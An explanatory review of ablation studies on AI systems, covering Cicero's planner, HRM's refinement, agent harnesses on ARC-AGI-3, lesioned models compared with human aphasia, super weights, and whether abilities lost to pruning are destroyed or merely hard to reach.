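Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, then all move their pieces at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. Cicero has a planning program that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how the two work together.

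The planner predicts what each player i will do by assuming that they want to maximise

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected payoff from choosing moves with probabilities $\pi_i$ while the others play $\pi_{-i}$. The second is a penalty for departing from $\tau_i$, the moves that a human would probably make after the conversation so far. The larger λ is, the closer the predictions stay to human play and the less they depend on expected payoff. In one test position, Cicero proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew Cicero's fleet. When England refused, it estimated about a 90% chance that England would attack and kept Cicero's armies on the coast.

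The planner then passes the intended moves to the language model, which writes messages that match them. To measure what the plan adds, Bakhtin and colleagues compared the full dialogue model with one that did not receive the plan and one that received neither the plan nor the state of the board. Experts rated messages for 126 situations.

| What the dialogue model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
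|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and plan | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Without the plan, the number of messages that did not fit Cicero's intended moves rose from 9 to 21. Most messages still made sense on the board, so another player could easily receive a reasonable offer of support when Cicero was about to do something else. The number of high-quality messages fell from 47 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also tested only single messages. Cicero always had its planner in its 40 games against people in an online league, where its average score was more than double that of its opponents.

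The reverse removal did much less harm. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The best condition yielded only 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

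Cicero's messages depended on its planner to some extent, but they contributed little to its success. Games between copies may underestimate the value of talking, since people might respond more to a good argument. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran two dozen games with human players. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell that it was an AI. In the earlier league, no message sent during a game had shown that a player suspected Cicero was an AI, but those players had only five minutes per turn to negotiate and nobody had asked them to look for one.

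### Repeated refinement in a small puzzle solver

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025, has only 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve inferring from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. They attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module and a fast module for details take turns updating a shared internal state.

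ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, measured HRM's score at 32% on puzzles that are not public, then tested its parts separately. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM does more computation than a transformer of equal size, which may explain part of the difference.

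HRM feeds its predicted grid back into itself and improves it over several passes, and this less advertised part mattered more. Training with two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score.

ARC Prize then varied the number of refinement passes separately in training and in use. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Most of the benefit was therefore already in the weights, much as AlphaGo Zero's network had absorbed the results of its search. An experimenter who removed refinement only from the finished model would have seriously underestimated its benefit.

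The scores also depended on training with the test puzzles' own examples. HRM receives a grid and a code identifying the puzzle, but not the examples, so it can attempt only puzzles whose examples it has already trained on. When ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 puzzles in the test, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, which suggests that much of what HRM learns is how to solve each particular puzzle.

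The later Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM scored 2%. This fits the analysis of HRM, although the two systems differ in other ways. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out that the original report on the new model also left open how much of the score comes from the architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or from knowledge of the specific tasks.

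### Agents without tools or memory

Most current systems of this kind are agents, in which a language model works through a task over many steps and calls other software. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) built an agent from copies of Qwen3-8B, with a web searcher, a coder, a file inspector and a structured memory, and removed these one at a time.

Removing the web searcher lowered the score on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, from 14.0% to 4.0%. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, the score fell from 23.0% to 13.3%. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 55.0% to 58.3%. Removing the memory lowered the AIME score by 18.3 points and the score on graduate-level science questions by 8.1 points. Removing the coder slightly improved both.

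The small gains are probably noise. If the AIME test had 60 problems, as the scores suggest, a rise of 3.3 points is two problems. The loss without memory would be 11 problems, which is harder to dismiss as noise. This loss is surprising because each AIME problem is self-contained and a single model would have all its earlier steps in its own text. The agent may need a memory for mathematics mainly because it divides the work among several copies, so the memory may partly solve a problem that the design created.

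*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) tests an agent with a planner, a router that sends requests to tools, an interface that describes the tools in ordinary language, and a verifier that triggers a new plan when something fails. Removing the interface caused the largest loss, cutting accuracy from 0.44 to 0.06. This is hard to interpret as a loss of reasoning, because a model that can't work out how to use its tools will fail however well it reasons. Removing the verifier cut accuracy to 0.15, which is better evidence that the agent needs to notice and repair its mistakes. The developers were testing their own design, and another agent might depend less on either part.

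*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that having a memory often makes more difference than having a better model. It cites a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, where agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks and agents that relied only on a long context completed about 45%. To test this claim, that gap has to be compared with the gap between two models on the same tasks, and results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a comparison of that kind.

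### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so wasted moves lower it. A model plays through a harness, software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts.

ARC Prize's usual harness is deliberately simple. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3%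 to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap on non-public games in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. Those scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter.

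The model is the same in both cases, so the 36-point difference comes from the harness. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work and does not supply a solver, unlike the software in AlphaGeometry. The adapter alone doesn't explain the 98.6%, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, though on different games. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and replacing it with Astra there added 55 points, more than Astra gained from the change of harness. The survey's claim about memory doesn't hold here, although Astra's score with the adapter could hardly have risen further.

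It is also unclear which feature caused the improvement, because OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra's results rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter, even though the model should have had little private reasoning to keep at that setting. Managing the long record of the game may therefore matter more than OpenAI's emphasis on retained reasoning suggests.

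Models other than OpenAI's also show large gains. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is the vendor's own figure. Adding software doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes an entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition whose best run had all the extra software turned off.

### The model's competence or the system's

The Standard harness can be seen as an ablation of the system that OpenAI sells. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation, which may explain some of the loss. ARC Prize defends the simple harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

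*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) to Sol's score without it (7.8%). TNW concludes that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. The distinction is less sharp than that, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The higher score is probably more informative for someone deciding whether to use Astra.

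Comparisons with people are harder to make. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But those testers could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next, which the Standard harness does not allow a model to do. In that respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

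Even a harness that treats all models alike rewards some skills more than others. In the Standard harness, Astra took notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own dense shorthand, and a model that reasoned equally well but took worse notes would have scored lower. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of score on its leaderboard, which should show whether the ranking of models changes with the harness.

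## How a damaged model sounds in conversation

Someone talking to a damaged model has only its text to go by, without the answer key that a benchmark provides, and people tend to assume that a fluent writer is also thinking clearly. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call this the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They note that it leads people to credit even very basic programs, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, with intelligence.

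"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, for example writing "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is using language to do something, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. A model can have much more formal competence than functional competence. GPT-2, for example, continued "The meaning of life is" with text that included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is correct English but means very little.

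People can lose most of their language and still be able to reason. Global aphasia, usually the result of a stroke, leaves a patient with only a handful of words, yet some patients can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect. A damaged model might instead lose its reasoning while keeping its language, which would be much harder to notice.

It is less clear whether models keep the two kinds of competence in separate parts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits in five models. A circuit is a small part of a network that can still do a task when researchers ablate everything outside it. The circuits for different formal tasks shared few components, so no single part of the network seems to handle all of grammar. However, a circuit for one formal task performed other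 formal tasks better than functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks showed the reverse. Removing components could therefore plausibly harm reasoning more than grammar.

### Symptoms borrowed from aphasia

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) describes damaged models in the terms clinicians use for patients. The researchers damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time in five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Four of the matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward part.

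To damage a matrix W, they set a random share s of its weights to zero:

$$\tilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

Each entry of the mask M is 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With s = 0.75, about three in four weights become zero. The tested values of s were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Each damaged model then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test that covers connected text, word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every answer for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored outputs from 2,528 different lesions. Many of the outputs were repeats, and the main comparisons use 44,527.

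Damaged models could sound very different depending on the lesion. The table shows what some of them wrote when prompted to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl.

| Matrix removed | Layer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 12 | "The boy is pushing the girl", over and over |
| Gate | 0 | "the", over and over |
| Up | 8 | "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." |
| Down | 11 | The girl is falling, in "a very sad scene" |

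Anyone would notice the first three. The last is grammatical and stays close to the subject, and a reader who hadn't seen the prompt might find nothing wrong with it. Even the intact model gave the girl a small blue toy that the prompt never mentioned, so an invented detail is a poor sign of damage in a model this small.

Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and attention damage did so in 56.8%. Models with feed-forward damage more often wrote text with no clear meaning, repeated stock phrases or wandered off the topic. The differences were small, around one to three percentage points for each symptom, but they persisted when Roll and colleagues compared lesions of similar severity.

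Their comparison of individual symptoms gives little support to their claim that attention damage mainly impairs fluency and the sounds of words. The eight symptoms they list with the largest differences were all more common after feed-forward damage, including false starts, which they count as a fluency symptom.

Damage to the earliest layers tended to produce short sentences without word endings or small grammatical words. Invented words and unclear meaning were most common after damage in the first half of the network. False starts and wrong sounds, such as "kneec" for a cutting tool, were most common after damage about 60% of the way through. But wrong sounds and similar errors each appeared in only about one response in 500, so that location is uncertain.

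Damage beyond about 70% of the small models' depth had almost no effect on any symptom, and the models could lose a whole matrix there and still sound normal. By contrast, the layer whose removal harms mathematics most in Qwen2.5-7B lies more than four-fifths of the way through. The comparison is loose, because Nepal and colleagues deleted whole layers from a larger model. But Roll and colleagues also tried a few lesions on a model with 7 billion parameters, and damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once. With a quarter of the gate weights missing across those layers, 41% of the responses got stuck in a loop.

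Models trained to follow instructions, the only kind most people talk to, showed 81% fewer symptoms than base models, though the mix of symptoms was similar. Some of that gap may exist before any damage, because base models often ramble anyway.

### How the symptoms compare with those of patients

Two earlier studies, *Emergent modularity in large language models* (2025) and *Component-level lesioning of language models reveals clinically aligned aphasia phenotypes* (2026), reported that damaged models reproduce types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues tested this by scoring 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings and transcripts, in the same way. The table gives the percentage of texts that showed each symptom, averaged over the symptoms in each category.

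| Kind of symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and word choice | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Sounds of words | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Loops, stock phrases and leaving the topic | 15.1 | 32.3 |

Trouble finding words, a common complaint in aphasia, appeared in 22.2% of the human texts but only 0.3% of the models' outputs. Loops were more common in the models' outputs (43.4%) than in the human texts (10.9%). The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set annotated by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted one of the classical aphasia syndromes, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

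Some of these gaps come from the way the models generated text. Roll and colleagues always took the most probable token, which encourages loops. In a follow-up test, they sampled with some randomness and penalised repetition, and the loops after gate damage disappeared. Chatbots usually sample, so a user would probably see fewer loops than the table suggests. The difference in the last row was inconsistent across models, and its 95% interval included zero.

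The human texts were mostly speech, and speakers without brain damage also hesitate and restart their sentences. A model that learned from written text would be less likely to do so, damaged or not, which could account for part of the gap in fluency. But a sixth of the human texts came from people without aphasia, so the patients' rates were probably higher than the table shows.

Roll and colleagues conclude that the patterns of human aphasia come from how the brain is organised and would not appear in every damaged language system. The near absence of word-finding trouble in the damaged models supports this fairly well. It also means that someone who expects a damaged model to sound like a stroke patient will probably miss the damage.

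### Repetition and rambling

Text degeneration, which means output that loops, repeats itself or rambles, is easier to measure than most of those symptoms. Shrestha and colleagues used two measures when they removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. One is the share of repeated 4-grams, which are sequences of four tokens in a row. In its usual form, it is

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different 4-grams}}{\text{total number of 4-grams}}$$

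If every word is one token, "The boy is pushing the girl" contains three 4-grams, all different, so it scores 0. Written three times in a row, it contains fifteen 4-grams, but only six are different, so it scores 0.6.

This measure would miss a model that gave the same short reply to every question, since no single reply repeats itself. The other measure, Self-BLEU, catches this by comparing each response with the rest. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a translation matches reference translations:

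$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is roughly the share of the response's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference texts, and b is a penalty for very short responses. Self-BLEU uses the other responses as the references and averages the scores over all responses. A response with shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and no penalty would score 0.49. Identical responses score 1.

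Removing early or late layers increased repetition the most. In some cases, such as layer 2 of Qwen, test scores also fell sharply, and a user would notice at once that something was wrong with the model. But in Qwen and Llama, text quality stayed largely intact near the layers whose removal caused sharp drops in mathematics and code.

In the farm example from that study, the damaged model gave 32 × 6 as 364, then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. The right answer is 1,344 eggs a week, but the model presented 2,448 in the same orderly layout as a correct solution. Repetition and Self-BLEU don't detect wrong digits, and a reader who skims the solution may also miss the error, although 2,448 eggs a week from 32 chickens is about 11 per chicken per day.

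Mistral without layer 24 had the opposite problem. It repeated itself much more, but its test scores did not fall. Shrestha and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model gave a valid response and then kept rambling. Even though its answers were right, a user would probably think this model was more badly damaged than the one that miscounted the eggs.

The two results resemble a double dissociation between reasoning and fluency, but they come from different models. Finding both in one model would be more convincing. The Mistral result may also be narrower than a loss of fluency. A model stops writing by producing a special token, and a model that has become less likely to produce it will ramble even if it can still write well. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar failure to finish in pruned reasoning models.

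### Single weights that fluent text depends on

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one parameter out of billions to zero can destroy a model's ability to generate text. They call such a parameter a super weight. Apple's summary of the research, *The “Super Weight”*, describes the output of Llama-7B without its super weight as "complete gibberish".

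The main measure of this damage is perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th one a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, and its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely options. Four other models collapsed similarly.

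Subramanian and colleagues then removed the largest weights from five more models and found no measurable effect. They present this as evidence that not every model is vulnerable, but they may just have removed the wrong weights. They partly acknowledge this when they say that size alone doesn't identify a super weight. In the models where the effect occurs, the weights that matter are the ones that cause an enormous spike in the network's activity.

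These spikes hardly depend on the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tested. A signal that barely changes between inputs can carry little information about any of them, so the super weights probably don't store grammar or vocabulary. More likely, the later layers rely on the spike's presence, just as a layer can rely on another layer's average output.

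OLMo-7B also shows that gibberish can be as misleading as fluency. Without its super weights, the model still correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 73.3% before and about 25% for guessing. The test was scored by how likely the model rated each answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. At a perplexity of 42,024, it could hardly have written a readable sentence, and anyone who tried to talk to it would have concluded that it knew nothing. The smaller OLMo-1B scored 27.0% without its super weights, which is close to guessing.

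Mixture-of-experts models may also depend heavily on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts significantly lowers the quality of a model's output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Talk about experience

Some removals change the tone of a model's writing but leave it coherent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active J-space concepts at each token. They limited the removal to the first third of the layers where the J-space is active, to keep the answers coherent.

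Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers such a request with words for sensation and feeling. After the removal, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but its tone was detached and mechanical. To measure the change, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 make three yes-or-no judgements about the experiential language in each response, then averaged them into a score. The score fell sharply for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Other disturbances of the same size, at the same layers and tokens, left the score near normal. These disturbances are a better control than the random directions in the fourteen-task experiment.

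Direct questions, such as what it is like to be the model right now, gave a smaller fall in the same direction.

The removal had the same effect when the model wrote about someone else. In one test, it had to describe what it is like for a person to open a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. Without the J-space concepts, the description was still detailed and about that person, but it read more like a log of events. Short stories also lost experiential language, though Opus 4.6 rated their quality only slightly lower. Sonnet quality had fallen much more in the fourteen-task experiment, but the heaviest ablation in that experiment covered more layers, and sonnets also require planned rhymes.

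Removing the components also flattened the model's descriptions of invented people in letters and stories, so the model seems to have lost a way of describing experience in general rather than access to its own states specifically. This makes it less likely that the detached prose is a sign of lost inner experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

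Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Removing the lens vectors for "thinking" and "feeling" should make the model less likely to say such words, whatever else it does. While the intact model narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the ten strongest concepts in 58% of the layer and token positions examined, and "feeling" in 17%. Removing only the vectors for such words would show whether the rest of the description also becomes flat.

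### What a human judge would notice

The evidence so far comes mostly from automatic measures and from models that graded other models. Human experts annotated some of the texts for the aphasia battery, but they were looking for symptoms, not judging how intelligent the writer seemed. None of these experiments had people talk with a damaged language model and then judge how well it could reason.

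The closest case is Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. Experts rated messages it wrote with and without access to its plan. The experts could check whether a message conflicted with Cicero's intended moves, but another player would find out only after Cicero had moved.

Turing tests, in which a person chats with a partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine, offer indirect evidence. In the public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also found that such factors mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

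ELIZA cannot reason, yet it passed as human in 22% of games in the 2023 test, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a later test in which participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the human. They picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o is far better than ELIZA at almost any task, so the participants can't have been responding mainly to reasoning.

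Style instructions seem to matter a great deal, even though telling a model to adopt a persona adds no reasoning ability. When the prompt told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. With the same prompt, they picked Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o does not measure the persona's effect, because they are different models.

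These results suggest that a loss of reasoning would be easy to miss in a short chat if the style survived, although seeming human is different from seeming intelligent, and a judge who had to rate intelligence might ask harder questions. If one message in twenty calls for a calculation and a damaged model gets half of these wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in a conversation with ten replies is about 22%. The other person would still have to check the sum to notice it. By contrast, a model that gets stuck in a loop in 43% of its replies, as the small models did in the aphasia study, would do so at least once in almost every conversation of that length.

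In the 2023 test, participants who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, detected the machine more accurately. Someone who knew that removing layers impairs a model's arithmetic could ask it to divide 120 by 0.4.

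## Whether a lost ability is destroyed or out of reach

When a damaged model gives a wrong answer, the removal may have destroyed something the model needs to find the right one, or the model may still be able to find it but no longer rank it as the most probable. Suppose an intact model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and a wrong one 30%, and damage swaps the two probabilities. If the model always writes its most probable answer (greedy decoding), it will now be wrong every time. If it samples ten answers instead, each with a 30% chance of being right, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once.

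The explanations predict different results on four tests.

| Test | If the ability is gone | If it is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer from a list | Little better than guessing | Mostly right |
| Rank of the right answer | No higher than for questions the model never could answer | Close to the top |
| Repeated sampling | The right answer rarely appears | It appears often |
| Retraining | Takes as much training as a new ability | A little is enough |

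### Recognising an answer without producing it

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero. They then asked the pruned model 200 questions in each of nine languages, both in open generation with greedy decoding and as multiple choice with likelihood scoring. Each question came with a passage.

One question was "When were the Azores discovered?" The intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model "the 15th century", which counted as wrong. Given four options, the pruned model still chose the right one, and the first token of the right answer ranked third among the tokens it could have started with. But 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer was only less precise. If the token in third place was "Around", its rank is also little evidence that the model still had the date.

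Wen and colleagues tracked the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by choosing an answer and by writing one. After pruning, the model could still choose the answer but not write it for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. The share may be lowest in English because the pruning method used English sample text to decide which weights to remove. Using text in all nine languages instead improved performance in both formats but left the gap between them unchanged.

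For the recognition-only questions, the right first token had a median rank of 3.5, which Wen and colleagues point out is high in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. But for questions that even the intact model got wrong, the median rank was 17, which is also very near the top. The difference between 3.5 and 17 is therefore better evidence than the comparison with the whole vocabulary, though much less dramatic.

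Repeated sampling gave a clearer result. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Some of those right answers must be luck, since extra attempts help any model. Over five runs, however, ten samples gave a right answer to 31.4% of the questions the pruned model had missed and only 19.5% of those the intact model had missed, so luck does not explain all of the pruned model's recovery.

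A single worked example in the prompt also helped, reducing the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have shown the model what form of answer to give, since one example could hardly have taught it to read Swahili. The form matters if the grader rejects an answer such as "the 15th century" because of how it is written.

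A larger limitation of the study is that the answer was in the passage, so pruning could not have erased it and could only have damaged the model's ability to find it. The result is therefore weak evidence about facts stored in the weights, which Jin and colleagues found to be more fragile under this kind of pruning. The passage also makes the multiple-choice test easier. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so the right one was probably often the only option that appeared in the passage. When Wen and colleagues tried wrong options with similar spelling, the pruned model's accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 82.1%, but those options also came from other questions.

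Some answers did seem to be lost. Sampling rescued 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Yet half of the previously correct answers in Bengali became recognition-only, the highest share of any language reported. This suggests that those answers survived, although the low sampling rate suggests that most did not. The writing system may be part of the reason. Wen and colleagues mention difficult tokenization, and a sampled answer has more chances to go wrong when a word takes many tokens.

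Smaller Qwen3 models were another exception. They lost at least as much accuracy in multiple choice as in open generation, which is what we would expect if pruning had destroyed the ability itself. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly. But size alone can't explain the difference, since 49.6% of previously correct answers became recognition-only in the small Phi-3-mini, compared with 28.1% in the larger Qwen3-8B.

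### Sampling whole solutions

These answers were only a few words long. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether complete solutions also survive. They removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B and let the model try each problem up to 64 times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Pruned, one attempt | Pruned, 64 attempts | Intact, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
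| GSM8K | 49.0 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 | 17.7 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.7 | 20.1 | 75.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 6.6 | 35.0 | 80.5 |

The study concludes that pruning makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions but does not erase them. This is fairly convincing for GSM8K, although the intact model should also have been given 64 attempts, as the pruned model was.

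The conclusion is much weaker for programming. If the pruned model had a 2.7% chance of solving each HumanEval task on each attempt, it would solve about 83% of them within 64 attempts. It solved 20.1%, so its successes were concentrated in about a fifth of the tasks, and it never wrote a working program for the rest.

Failure in repeated sampling is poor evidence that an ability is gone, especially when answers are long. If a model has a 10% chance of making a fatal error at each token, it will write a correct 100-token program only about once in 38,000 attempts, even if it still ranks the correct token first at every step. Success in repeated sampling, however, is good evidence that the ability survives.

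### Recovery training

Retraining might show whether an ability is destroyed or out of reach if sampling can't. After removing a quarter of a model's layers, Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned model on the intact model's answers to a large set of general prompts. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to about 90% of its original performance on classification (multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood), but only to 63.4% on tests with open generation.

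These averages exaggerate the contrast, because guessing earns points only on the multiple-choice tests. Llama's HellaSwag score recovered to 48.8%, which is 83% of the original. After subtracting the 25% that guessing earns from both scores, it recovered to about 70% of the original, compared with 76% for GSM8K. Programming did lag behind, at 63% of the original on HumanEval+ and 39% on MBPP+. MMLU recovered almost completely, even after allowing for guessing.

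Shrestha and colleagues then tried more favourable conditions. They retrained all the weights of three pruned models on 53,806 solutions that the intact models had written for GSM8K training problems, and tested them on new GSM8K problems. The last column of the table gives the best GSM8K score they report for the same model with about a quarter of its layers removed and different training.

| Model | Intact | After full retraining on GSM8K | Best with other training |
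|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | about 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 28.5% |

None of the models came close to its original score. But Llama and Mistral could clearly regain more than 51.5% and 11.3%, because Llama did better after training on general prompts, and Mistral did better after general prompts followed by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The Mistral comparison is slightly unfair because that version had lost seven layers instead of eight. Its score also fell sharply when the reinforcement learning went on for too long. A lack of variety may have held back full retraining, which used only about 7,500 different problems with eight solutions to each.

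The method of training matters even more. A damaged model that learns from finished solutions gets no practice continuing from its own imperfect text. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues therefore had the pruned model write its own answers and trained it to match the intact model's probabilities at every token. In their test, removing nine layers from Qwen3-4B lowered its GSM8K score from 88.1% to 1.1%. Training on solutions from the intact model, roughly as Shrestha and colleagues had done, raised the score to 32.8%. The new method raised it to 62.7% with the same prompts, and to 72.7% after three passes through them.

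Recovery also depended on the subject of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the mathematics prompts with more of the others, the GSM8K score recovered only to 8.0%. Without the programming prompts, the HumanEval score recovered to 0.6%, compared with 43.9% for the full mixture. In a check before recovery training, 84% of the pruned model's outputs had ended in a loop. If looping had been the only fault, fixing it with programming and conversation prompts should have restored the model's mathematics as well. Either the removal had also damaged something specific to mathematics, or the model was partly relearning mathematics.

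Pruned models can keep repeating themselves even after recovery training. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned Llama models still did so in about 63% of outputs after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions, compared with 12% to 15% for unpruned models.

These models may have had too little training, but Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which had far more, also did poorly when Shrestha and colleagues tested it. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After some further training on instructions by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, about half and a third of the respective comparison scores. It also remained poor at single-digit arithmetic with no written steps.

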